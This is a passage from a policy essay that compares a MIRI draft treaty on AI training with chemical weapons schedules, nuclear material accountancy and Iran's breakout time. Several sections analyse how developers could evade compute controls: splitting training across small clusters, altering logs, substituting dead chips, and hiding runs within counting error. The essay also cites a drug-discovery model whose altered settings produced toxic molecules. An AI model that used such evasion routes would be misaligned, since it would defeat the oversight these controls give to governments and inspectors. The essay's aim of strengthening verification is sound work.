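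Throughout those years, the general purpose criterion made it illegal to hold a Novichok agent as a weapon. But a laboratory could make one for defensive research without declaring it as a Schedule 1 chemical, and the one-tonne ceiling did not apply. Listing the agents imposed both requirements. The OPCW (2020) told members that the existing Schedule 1 declaration rules applied to the new entries, so nobody had to negotiate a special regime.

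The OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024) lists 2,236 scheduled chemicals that members had declared by the end of 2023, 84 of them under the new entries. Some of the work with those 84 presumably predated the new entries and had gone unreported. The count also shows why an entry can name a family instead of a single substance. Chemists can vary parts of a molecule in many combinations, and a family entry covers even those that nobody has made yet.

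In March 2026 a working group of fifteen experts reported to the OPCW on whether AI could make the lists more outdated. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that thousands of chemicals related to known agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. Drug-discovery software can also search among these chemicals. In one study the group cites, researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model, and it generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity. The group also warns that AI might identify ways to make known agents from unscheduled precursors.

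These are serious reasons to expect more gaps in the lists, but predicting toxicity is only a small part of making a weapon. Someone still has to produce the substance in quantity, keep it stable and find a way to spread it. The working group thinks that AI and automated laboratories may reduce the skill this takes, but notes that such laboratories are still most common in advanced research settings. However, clients can already send experiments to some of them over the internet without buying any chemicals themselves. An investigator would then learn less from purchase records than before.

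The group wants the OPCW to use AI to look for dangerous chemicals and unlisted synthesis routes before anyone else exploits them, and to compile signs of misuse, such as unusual queries to chemistry software. That could shorten the delay before a threat is listed, but none of the group's sixteen recommendations would change the schedules. Members would still have to agree to each addition, and they were slow to add the Novichok agents even though the danger was public knowledge.

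### The tiers in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, also grades what it controls. Its definition of dangerous AI activities uses the chemical term, covering "precursor steps" as well as the final step to superintelligence. Article IV sorts training runs by their total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), which raises its own counting problems.

| Size of training run | Rule in the MIRI draft | Nearest rule for chemicals |
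|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | A research laboratory may make less than 100 g a year of Schedule 1 chemicals without declaring it |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and approved techniques only | Schedule 2 sites declare their plans and accept inspection, but need no approval from the OPCW |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, unless the technical body grants an exception | A country may not hold more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals |
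| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Prohibited, unless the technical body grants an exception | Being a precursor in the last stage of making an agent is a reason to put a chemical on Schedule 1 |

The draft does not regulate training runs below 10²² FLOP. A run of that size would take about a week on sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around half a million dollars in 2025, so hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed the threshold by accident. Scher and colleagues report that models trained at this scale have so far appeared innocuous. The CWC's exemption for small laboratories is similarly meant to keep inspectors away from work too small to be worth their time.

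The middle tier is much stricter than Schedule 2, under which an ink maker tells its government what it plans to do and then does it. Under the draft, a developer has to hand over all its training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. It can't start the run until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. The technical body can also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. No tier of the CWC has a licensing system like this, run by two rival states.

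The lower limit on further training deals with models that developers finished before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 that took more than 10²⁴ operations to train as of mid-2025. Many have openly released weights, so a treaty could not realistically stop people from running them, but it could try to stop people from making them much more capable with additional training. Most of the work needed to produce a better model has already been done, as most of the work needed to produce a chemical agent has been done by the time someone has a late-stage precursor, so it makes sense to allow less additional training.

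The draft treats new techniques in the opposite way from the schedules. A chemical is free of the special controls until members list it, whereas a training technique that uses more than 10²² operations is forbidden until the technical body puts it on an approved list. Slow listing left Novichok agents off the schedules for decades, but under the draft it would hold back new training methods, including harmless ones. This protects better against surprises, but more research would be lost. The approved list also doesn't cover new methods that work with fewer than 10²² operations, so the draft relies on separate research restrictions for those.

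### When the dangerous thing is also the useful one

Schedule 1 was comparatively easy to fill because nerve agents have few uses other than as weapons. General-purpose AI models are harder to place because the ability that helps an inspector understand a chemical process could also help someone who wants to misuse it. The OPCW's working group lists large language models among the tools that people could use to undermine the Chemical Weapons Convention. But it also wants the organisation to build a secure chatbot for its staff and an AI system to help process declarations, and its members used AI in preparing their report.

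If negotiators applied the CWC's criteria literally to the most capable general models, the models might be judged high-risk, but they would not meet the criterion of having little or no permitted use. They would probably join phosgene on the least restrictive list, where producers must declare what they make and accept inspections but can make any amount. The chemical schedules are therefore a good precedent for declaring and inspecting large general models, but a poor one for prohibiting them.

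Scher and colleagues could reply that phosgene cannot kill everyone, and that if an AI model might, its usefulness to office workers should count for less than phosgene's usefulness to plastics makers. This is consistent, but someone who accepts their estimate of the danger does not need the CWC to justify a prohibition, and citing the CWC does little to persuade someone who rejects that estimate.

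Scher and colleagues sort training runs into tiers by size alone, whereas a chemical's place on the schedules depends on both its danger and its civilian uses. Their prohibited tier includes runs of a size that companies already use for commercial models. DeepSeek-V3, a general model from a Chinese company, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit, and they describe it as near the state of the art in August 2025. People could keep using it, so the immediate loss would be smaller than if a chemical treaty had closed the phosgene plants, but they would lose most of the improvement that larger training runs might have brought.

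Scher and colleagues would prefer to sort models by what they can do, which would be closer to how the schedules work, but they use size because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Chemists knew from experience what mustard gas did to people, and the first criterion for Schedule 1 is whether a chemical has a history as a weapon. Superintelligence has no such history, so the closest chemical criterion is resemblance. Members may list a substance because its structure is closely related to that of a known agent and they expect similar properties. A regulator could reason the same way about a larger version of a worrying model, but the inference would be less reliable, since the fear is that the larger model will have abilities its predecessor lacked.

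### Separating narrow systems

The draft does allow some civilian use, through exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The Director-General of the technical body decides which activities are safe enough, but any member of the Executive Council can veto the decision. An exception might allow a supervised run above 10²⁴ operations, or make approval the default for a smaller one. Scher and colleagues hope to stop more capable general models while still letting people build useful narrow ones.

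For some AI systems the separation looks practical. An inspector who can see the training code and data can tell whether a model is being trained only on medical scans, or only on footage from a car's cameras. This might be better evidence than a chemical inspector gets at an ink factory. The factory's thiodiglycol can be made into mustard gas whatever the owner uses it for today, but a model trained only to find tumours in scans has no obvious way to start planning or writing software.

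Products with a narrow purpose but general abilities are difficult to classify. A medical assistant that discusses a patient with a doctor has to understand ordinary language and a good deal about the world, so its developer may start from a general model and add medical training. An inspector who knows only that the result is "medical technology" knows who it is for but little about what else it can do. The schedules list substances rather than customers, so thiodiglycol stays on Schedule 2 even when the buyer makes ink. An exception for AI would likewise have to depend on the model's data and abilities instead of its market. Much of the software that people now find most useful would then fail to qualify.

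A narrow system can also be dangerous in its own field. The OPCW's working group cites a study in which a drug-discovery model could propose highly toxic molecules. The MIRI draft aims to prevent superintelligence, and nobody expects a drug-discovery model to turn into one, so the example does not count against the draft. But a government that also worried about chemical weapons could not assume that narrow systems are safe. It would need a second classification for misuse, and the same model might rank lowest in one and highest in the other.

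Article IV gives examples of safe activities but no criteria for deciding whether others are safe, which it leaves to the Director-General. The CWC's written criteria would be worth copying, even though applying them takes judgement. A developer seeking an exception would know what it had to show, and a member that vetoed one would have to justify the veto under the agreed criteria.

### Proving a purpose or presuming one

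The CWC backs up its lists with a test of purpose, and the MIRI draft has a similar one. The draft's Article I forbids anyone to seek superintelligence "by any means", so a developer who pursued it through many small training runs would break the agreement even if none of them crossed a threshold. But the accuser would have to prove that aim, with less evidence than in chemistry. Several tonnes of a nerve agent have no plausible peaceful use, whereas a small training run meant to advance superintelligence may look much like one meant to improve a translation program.

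Under the CWC, an excessive quantity of thiodiglycol is evidence of a forbidden purpose, but its owner can try to explain it. The draft presumes a forbidden purpose for any training above its limits, whatever the explanation, so inspectors don't have to prove one. They might seldom win that argument, since a company could always claim, perhaps truthfully, that it wanted its enormous model for customer service.

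An honest company that miscounts its operations would come under the same presumption. The draft would require it to stop the run and get approval before continuing, which is a proportionate first response. But Article II gives the company no way to rebut the presumption, though governments could take the disagreement to the draft's dispute process.

The CWC also has one rule that does not depend on intentions. It defines a chemical weapons production facility by what the equipment can make. With narrow exceptions, the definition covers any plant designed to make a tonne or more a year of a Schedule 1 chemical, or of any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and for which the country has no permitted use above one tonne a year. This definition is a closer precedent for the MIRI presumption than the general purpose criterion is. It is fair because hardly anyone has an innocent reason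 to build such a plant.

Many companies have an innocent reason to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, so the presumption would be wrong about them far more often. Advance authorisation would reduce the unfairness for a company making medical software or self-driving cars, because it could apply for an exception, and not applying would be suspicious. A company that wanted to build a better general assistant for office work would have no listed exception to apply under. If it went ahead anyway, the agreement would treat it as trying to build superintelligence, even if everyone involved knew it was trying to sell office software.

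## Counting nuclear material and counting computing power

The limits in the MIRI draft depend on counting chips and arithmetic operations. Nuclear inspectors have counted uranium and plutonium for more than fifty years, using a form of bookkeeping called material accountancy. Its record gives some idea of what a similar count for AI could achieve.

The rules for counting nuclear material come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153. It is the model for the safeguards agreements that states without nuclear weapons sign under the NPT. Its objective is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Because the objective includes unknown purposes, inspectors who find plutonium missing don't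 have to prove that it went into a bomb.

### From declaration to inventory

A state first sets up its own accounting system and declares its nuclear material to the agency. The main procedures begin when uranium is pure enough for a fuel or enrichment plant to use, so they do not cover mining or ore processing. Before that point, states report only certain imports and exports. The consultants of 1946 had wanted an unauthorised mine to be the first warning, so accounting starts a step later than they would have liked.

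The state also describes each plant's layout and how material moves through it. The agency uses this description to divide the plant into material balance areas, zones where people can measure all the material that enters, leaves or stays. A state can ask for a special area around a step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors measure what goes in and out without watching the process.

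Within each area, the operator records every change batch by batch. According to the IAEA's 2022 glossary, additions include deliveries and the plutonium a reactor produces. Removals include shipments, measured waste and losses from radioactive decay. Inspectors compare these accounts with the plant's operating records. A reactor's heat output, for example, helps them work out how much plutonium it should have made. The agency also matches shipments with receipts, so a government that falsified one side of a transfer would need help from the other side.

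Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and some seals contain a circuit that logs each opening. A broken seal does not prove theft, since someone may have broken it by accident, so inspectors measure the material again to find out whether any is missing.

At the end of each accounting period, typically a year, the operator takes a physical inventory by measuring all the material present. Inspectors check the inventory by counting and weighing items, taking samples and measuring radiation. In its technical conclusion, the agency states how much material is unaccounted for in each area and how accurate that figure is.

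### How much and how soon

The IAEA's glossary lists significant quantities and conversion times. A conversion time is the time needed to turn a material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The timeliness goals in the last column come from the glossary's 2001 edition and set how soon inspectors should be able to detect the abrupt removal of one significant quantity.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
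|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused compounds, fresh fuel or scrap | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, including natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |
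| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Conversion times are based on the assumption that the state has already built the necessary workshops, practised with substitute metals and tested the other parts of the bomb. They exclude the time to move the material and assemble the weapon. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's guidance that, under these assumptions, detection time should roughly match conversion time. The one-month detection goal for plutonium metal misses that standard. A fully prepared government could have bomb parts within ten days of taking the metal, while inspectors who met their goal might not yet have noticed.

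### Material unaccounted for

After each inventory, accountants calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 400 kg left. If the inventory comes to 340 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 60 kg, more than seven significant quantities.

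In a store of intact fuel rods, MUF should be zero because workers are counting whole objects. Any other result suggests that someone made a mistake or took material. A plant that handles powders and liquids seldom gets zero, even when nobody has taken anything, because powder sticks in cracks and corners, some plutonium leaves in waste that is hard to measure, and every instrument has some error. MUF can also be negative, in which case the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

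The IAEA's expected uncertainties for these balances are based on operating experience from the 1970s. They range from 0.2% at an enrichment plant to 1% at a reprocessing plant, which chemically separates plutonium from used fuel. Reprocessing plants handle so much plutonium that 1% can still be a large amount.

Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, quote a calculation by Shirley Johnson, who headed the agency's safeguards project for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan. Rokkasho's designers planned for 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, about 1% of it plutonium:

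- 800 tonnes × 1% = 8,000 kg of plutonium a year
- 8,000 kg × 1% uncertainty = 80 kg
- 80 kg ÷ 8 kg = ten significant quantities

The glossary's 1% is a standard deviation, so measurement error alone would put the balance off by more than 80 kg about a third of the time. The 60 kg in the example above could easily be error, but it could also be stolen plutonium, and no one can tell which from the balance alone.

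Inspectors must choose how large a discrepancy should raise an alarm. An expert group that advises the agency recommended a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms less than 5% of the time. If errors follow a bell curve, holding false alarms to 5% at a plant like Rokkasho means ignoring any MUF below about 132 kg. The actual loss would then have to reach about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, to give a 95% chance of an alarm. If someone took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5% to about 6%.

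Kuperman and colleagues give a similar figure of 246 kg for a plant of this size. They report that the agency could not meet the experts' standard and adopted a looser goal based on what its instruments could detect. A lower alarm level would catch more thefts but also interrupt work more often at plants where nothing had been stolen, and operators who get too many false alarms have been known to ignore them or switch the system off.

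### What inspectors do about the error

One remedy is to take inventory more often. In a week, a plant like Rokkasho would handle about 154 kg, and 1% of that is only 1.5 kg. Kuperman and colleagues cite 1990 work by Marvin Miller of MIT showing that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden loss of a single significant quantity. But a full inventory of a large plant, including cleaning out the equipment, takes about a week, which would leave no time to operate.

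Inspectors use near-real-time accountancy, in which instruments and calculations estimate how much material is inside a plant's equipment while it runs. *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (2014) describes its introduction at a Japanese site with four large plutonium plants, where standard accounting could not give inspectors high confidence of detecting missing material in time. The estimates also have errors. One system at Rokkasho, designed for relatively pure mixtures of plutonium and uranium, had a total uncertainty of 6%. Taking 150 grams a week would also be much harder to notice than taking 8 kg at once, although the yearly total would be about the same.

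Seals and cameras help where the plant's layout allows. Some reprocessing plants have seals on tanks of dissolved plutonium and cameras over the pools where used fuel arrives. But there are too many pipes, valves and pumps to watch them all. Johnson recommended adding random inspections at short notice, so that an operator could not predict when it could move material undetected.

Planning ahead has helped only partly. According to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, safeguards talks with the IAEA began in 1988, when no model existed for a plant of that size. The agency still agreed to share an on-site laboratory with the operator to save money, which could let the operator tamper with samples.

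Discrepancies at smaller Japanese plants can last for years, even when the timeliness goal for the material is one month. At a fuel plant in Tokai, plutonium stuck inside the sealed boxes where workers handled it, and by 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator could measure the stuck material only to within about 15%, or 10 kg, so it could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. It refused to cut the boxes open until an American campaign group publicised the problem. It then spent $100 million on removing and replacing old equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg, though still not below 8 kg.

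A pipe at Britain's THORP reprocessing plant leaked a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Nobody noticed for eight months, although the operator and European inspectors had said in 2001 that near-real-time accountancy was fully working there. Accounting still did better than the plant's leak detectors, several of which were broken. The first warning came when staff saw that the plutonium measured on arrival no longer matched what the used fuel should have contained.

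Kuperman and colleagues argue from this record that governments should not allow new plants of this kind until safeguards improve. They report no confirmed theft in any of these cases. They give strong evidence that accountants could not have ruled one out, but a government stealing plutonium would also have had to evade the cameras and seals and work on the material in secret. One of their examples is weak because they treat a 19.8 kg discrepancy at an Iranian laboratory as a suspected diversion, although the material was natural uranium, for which a significant quantity is ten tonnes.

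### The chip register

An AI ledger could count chips, the clusters they form, or the operations they carry out. The MIRI draft uses all three. Its unit for chips is the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, 990 trillion operations per second using 16-bit numbers, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

Scher and colleagues define a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with a combined speed above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to one cluster if they sit in the same place, are in machines connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network at any speed. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers would reach the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it. Every covered cluster would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Owners could keep their chips, though those with small clusters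 might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

Article V would run the chip register somewhat like a nuclear account, with tighter control over movements.

| | Nuclear material | Chips in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the main account | Uranium in mines and ore plants | Sets of chips below the cluster limit |
| Opening declaration | Inventory of declared material | Register of all covered clusters within 120 days, with location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available and connections |
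| Updates | Reports of changes, and a periodic physical inventory | A new register at least every 90 days |
| Transfers | States report transfers abroad, and the agency matches shipments with receipts | 14 days' notice and approval in advance, even within one country |
| Leaving the account | When material is used up, heavily diluted or practically irrecoverable | When inspectors certify that a chip has been destroyed, so broken chips still count |

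Under Article VI, inspectors would track new chips from fabrication to installation, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making chips.

The opening declaration would be the hardest part. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. If a country leaves a cluster out of its first register, every later balance can still add up. Nuclear accounting has the same weakness when a state never declares some of its material.

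Governments might accept the register itself more easily. Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. He roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be similar to that of nuclear inspections, or lower. Secrecy inside the buildings may cause more trouble. In 2004 Brazil hid much of its Resende enrichment plant from IAEA inspectors behind walls and coverings to protect its technology, and the two sides took months to agree on access.

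### Checking the limit of 16 chips

The draft's limit on unmonitored chips has to fit its limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, the point at which a training run needs approval. They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed, and achieve half their theoretical maximum:

- 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second
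- 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) = about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

The arithmetic is right. With 16-bit numbers the run would take about 14.6 days. The draft counts operations in whichever way gives the higher total, so a developer could not lower the count by switching to less precise numbers.

At the faster rate, 16 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, where the general ban on new training begins. Scher and colleagues reasonably call this somewhat impractical. But the draft also bans more than 10²³ operations of further training on older models. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips, worth half a million dollars, could reach that threshold in 73 days, starting from a model that is already capable. The draft checks its limit on unmonitored hardware against the other two thresholds but not this one.

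Splitting the work would also save time. Ten clusters of 16 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in the same 73 days if the slow connections between them didn't reduce their speed. The draft forbids this because it counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would have to discover that ten places they had no routine reason to visit were connected. Scher and colleagues say the limit may need to be lowered, for instance to eight H100-equivalents. That would double the time each cluster needs and make hidden clusters harder to find.

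### Whole chips and passing operations

Chips are easier to count than plutonium powder because they are separate items, like fuel rods. They last for years, and many have serial numbers, while some powder sticks to the inside of pipes. A chip register should therefore show zero material unaccounted for (MUF), so a single missing chip is a reason to investigate.

Some ways of deceiving nuclear inspectors would also work at data centres. The IAEA's glossary describes how an operator might borrow material from another site during an inspection or replace missing items with dummies. A data centre operator could likewise borrow chips or fill a rack with dead ones. Inspectors would detect most borrowing if they compared serial numbers across sites, and a test calculation would expose a dead chip.

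However, a complete set of chips shows only that the owner could do a certain amount of work. The same chip can run an old model for office workers one day and train a forbidden one the next. Plutonium also has peaceful and military uses, but a government generally has to take it out of the civilian plant to use it in a bomb, which leaves a gap in the account. Misusing chips leaves no such gap, because a developer can do it without moving them.

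Inspectors would therefore want an account of operations as well. They could estimate how many operations a data centre's chips performed in a year, subtract the work its owner declared, and treat the rest as unaccounted for. This method has the same problem as the accounting at Rokkasho. At half their theoretical maximum, 10,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations a year. A 1% error in that estimate is 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the largest training run the draft allows. An error of that size could hide a forbidden run in a medium-sized data centre's annual account, and the largest data centres have many times more chips.

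When a seal breaks or a balance looks wrong, inspectors can measure the plutonium again by cleaning out the equipment and weighing what they find, as they eventually did at Tokai. A training run leaves nothing comparable to measure, since the chips are unchanged afterwards and the electricity bill shows that they were used but not what for. Logs might show more, but the owner of the computers may be able to alter them. An AI inspectorate would depend much more on monitoring the chips during use, and it could not fill a gap in its observations later by taking an inventory.

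The trained model is harder still to account for. An AI ledger could record a new set of model weights just as nuclear accountants record the plutonium that a reactor makes, but copying the file would leave the material unaccounted for (MUF) at zero. Running the model does not use up the weights either. A ledger of computing power could help stop someone from making a forbidden model, but it would do little to trace copies.

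### Compute thresholds in existing law

Governments already use training compute in law, though for a milder purpose than the MIRI draft does. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may argue that its model should not be subject to these duties, which the MIRI draft's presumption does not allow. The Commission can also impose the duties on a model below the threshold.

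California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers must publish information about these models when they release them, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds after amendments that brought it close to California's law.

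None of these laws forbids a training run because of its size, and all of them rely mainly on developers to count the computing power they use. An honest company can comply with all three by keeping records and doing extra safety work, so a miscount near the threshold does limited harm. The MIRI draft would ban training runs starting at a tenth of the European figure and a hundredth of the American one. Under a ban, the same miscount could determine whether a developer may train the model at all.

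Critics object that training compute is a poor measure of danger. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. Small models can outperform larger ones, and developers can improve a model after its main training run with better data or by letting it compute for longer before it answers. A fixed compute threshold will therefore miss some dangerous models and include some harmless ones. It will also become less effective as training methods improve.

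Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to this kind of criticism in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is a crude measure and want regulators to use it only as a first filter. Developers can estimate a model's compute before training starts, and a threshold spares most small developers any burden. Closer tests can then help determine which models above the threshold need stricter treatment.

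This is a good defence of the European and American laws, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to do some paperwork and testing. It helps the MIRI draft less, because the draft stops developers from training such a model, so nobody can test it more closely.

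## How quickly a permitted stockpile becomes a weapon

Other governments can learn what a country has from an accurate count, but they also want to know how soon it could make a weapon if it stopped obeying the rules. Arms-control analysts call this the breakout time. For uranium, it usually means the time from a decision to break the limits until the country has enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. It excludes the months needed to build the device. For AI, it would mean the time until a developer has a prohibited model.

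Breakout time depends on how much work remains and how fast the country can do it. With uranium, most of the enrichment work comes early, so a stock that looks far from weapons grade may already have had most of that work done.

### Separative work

Natural uranium is about 0.711% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. An enrichment plant splits its feed into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with less. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. They start with a function that assigns a value to uranium at each level of enrichment:

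V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

Here x is the share of uranium-235, written as a fraction (0.05 for 5%), and ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. The separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

Separative work = P·V(xp) + W·V(xw) − F·V(xf)

P, W and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and xp, xw and xf are their shares of uranium-235. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, so F = P + W and F·xf = P·xp + W·xw. The mass of product and the three shares therefore determine the masses of feed and tails.

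Policy analysts often use the example of 1 kg of uranium at 90%, made from natural uranium with tails at 0.3%:

- F = (0.90 − 0.003) ÷ (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.2 kg of natural uranium, so W = 217.2 kg
- V(0.90) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869
- 1 × 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869 = about 193 units

The same formula gives the remaining work for a country that already has partly enriched uranium. For these later steps, the table uses an assumed tails level of 0.711%, the same as natural uranium, so that the plant can reuse the tails as feed.

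| Starting material | Amount needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work remaining | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 kg | 193 units | 0% |
| 3.67% | 30 kg | 52 units | 73% |
| 5% | 21 kg | 43 units | 78% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 16 units | 92% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 4 units | 98% |

The early steps of enrichment take so much work because the plant has to remove most of the material then. Only about one atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, the useful kind, and by the time the uranium reaches 5%, the plant has removed about nine-tenths of the material. From 60%, it has to remove only about a third of the remainder to reach weapons grade.

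These shares measure work rather than time, and a plant set up to make reactor fuel may need changes before it can enrich uranium further. A different assumption about tails would shift the numbers somewhat, but under any reasonable assumption, reaching 5% takes a substantial share of the work needed to reach 90%. A treaty that limits the level of enrichment can therefore leave a short final step unless it also limits how much material a country keeps and how fast it can enrich more.

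### What the 2015 deal capped

Iran's July 2015 agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States limited all three. The accompanying Security Council resolution, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), recalls the right of NPT members to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The negotiators let Iran continue enriching uranium but tried to keep the country about a year from a bomb.

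Under the deal, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, measured as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. That amount contains about 203 kg of uranium. Iran could enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type at its Natanz plant. Another 1,044 could stay at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, but could not enrich uranium. Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges before the deal. It put the surplus into storage under IAEA monitoring and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, mainly to Russia. The US government said the deal would lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year and keep it there for ten years.

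The one-year estimate follows from a rough calculation. The IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235 is about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which takes about 5,360 units of enrichment work to produce from natural uranium. Iran's permitted stock would have supplied about a quarter of that material, leaving about 4,400 units. Analysts usually estimate that Iran's oldest centrifuges each do a little under one unit a year, so 5,060 of them would need about a year.

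Either cap alone would have been much weaker. Iran could have enriched enough uranium for a weapon in about four months if only its machines had been capped, or in about three months if only its stock of 3.67% uranium had been capped and it had used all 19,000 machines.

Verification was fairly cheap. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the annual cost of monitoring the deal, together with the wider inspections Iran had accepted alongside it, at €10.4 million.

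### From 3.67% to 60%

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and brought back American sanctions. A year later Iran began dropping its commitments one by one, and by 23 February 2021 it had stopped carrying out any of them. It started enriching uranium to 20% that January and to 60% in April. In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal. The agency then lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making, and says it will never be able to reconstruct the record.

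Some of Iran's later steps were retaliation. In November 2024 it responded to a critical resolution at the IAEA by announcing that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* By June 2025 it had installed more than 20,000 centrifuges at three plants.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran's stock of uranium hexafluoride, measured by uranium content, included 2,391.1 kg enriched up to 2%, 6,024.4 kg up to 5%, 184.1 kg up to 20% and 440.9 kg up to 60%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 60% material. By the arithmetic above, the 60% material could yield about 293 kg at 90%, or ten significant quantities. Producing the first would take about 114 units of work, compared with 5,360 from natural uranium.

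The uranium enriched to up to 5% could have supplied material for about another ten bombs, but enriching it to weapons grade would have taken about ten times as much work per bomb as starting from the more highly enriched stock. The higher enrichment had therefore added little to the number of bombs Iran could eventually make, and had mainly reduced the time other governments would have to react.

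Iran's enrichment to 60% broke the limits of the 2015 deal, but Iran had declared the material, and the NPT sets no ceiling on enrichment. A country can therefore get this close to a bomb under the treaty while inspectors account for all its material. Before the war, the IAEA had "no indication" of a systematic programme to make a weapon, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. The agency also said that no other country without nuclear weapons enriched uranium to 60%.

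### The strikes and the missing stock

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The same day, Iran told the agency it intended to set up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that morning and they never went. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later.

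The IAEA concluded from satellite images that the strikes had extensively damaged both enrichment plants at Natanz and probably caused very significant damage at Fordow. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) quotes the institute's conclusion that those plants had "no identifiable route" to producing weapons-grade uranium. Grossi, the IAEA's head, said that the strikes had considerably delayed Iran's ability to make a bomb, but that a country with the knowledge can rebuild.

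The uranium probably survived better than the centrifuges. The IAEA and Western governments believe most of the 60% stock is intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, and diplomats have said much of it was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Enriching all of it to 90% would take about 1,200 units of enrichment work, compared with some 56,000 if Iran had to start from natural uranium. A secret plant could therefore be far smaller than the ones Israel and the United States destroyed. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials have said the country no longer enriches uranium, but inspectors have not been able to check this.

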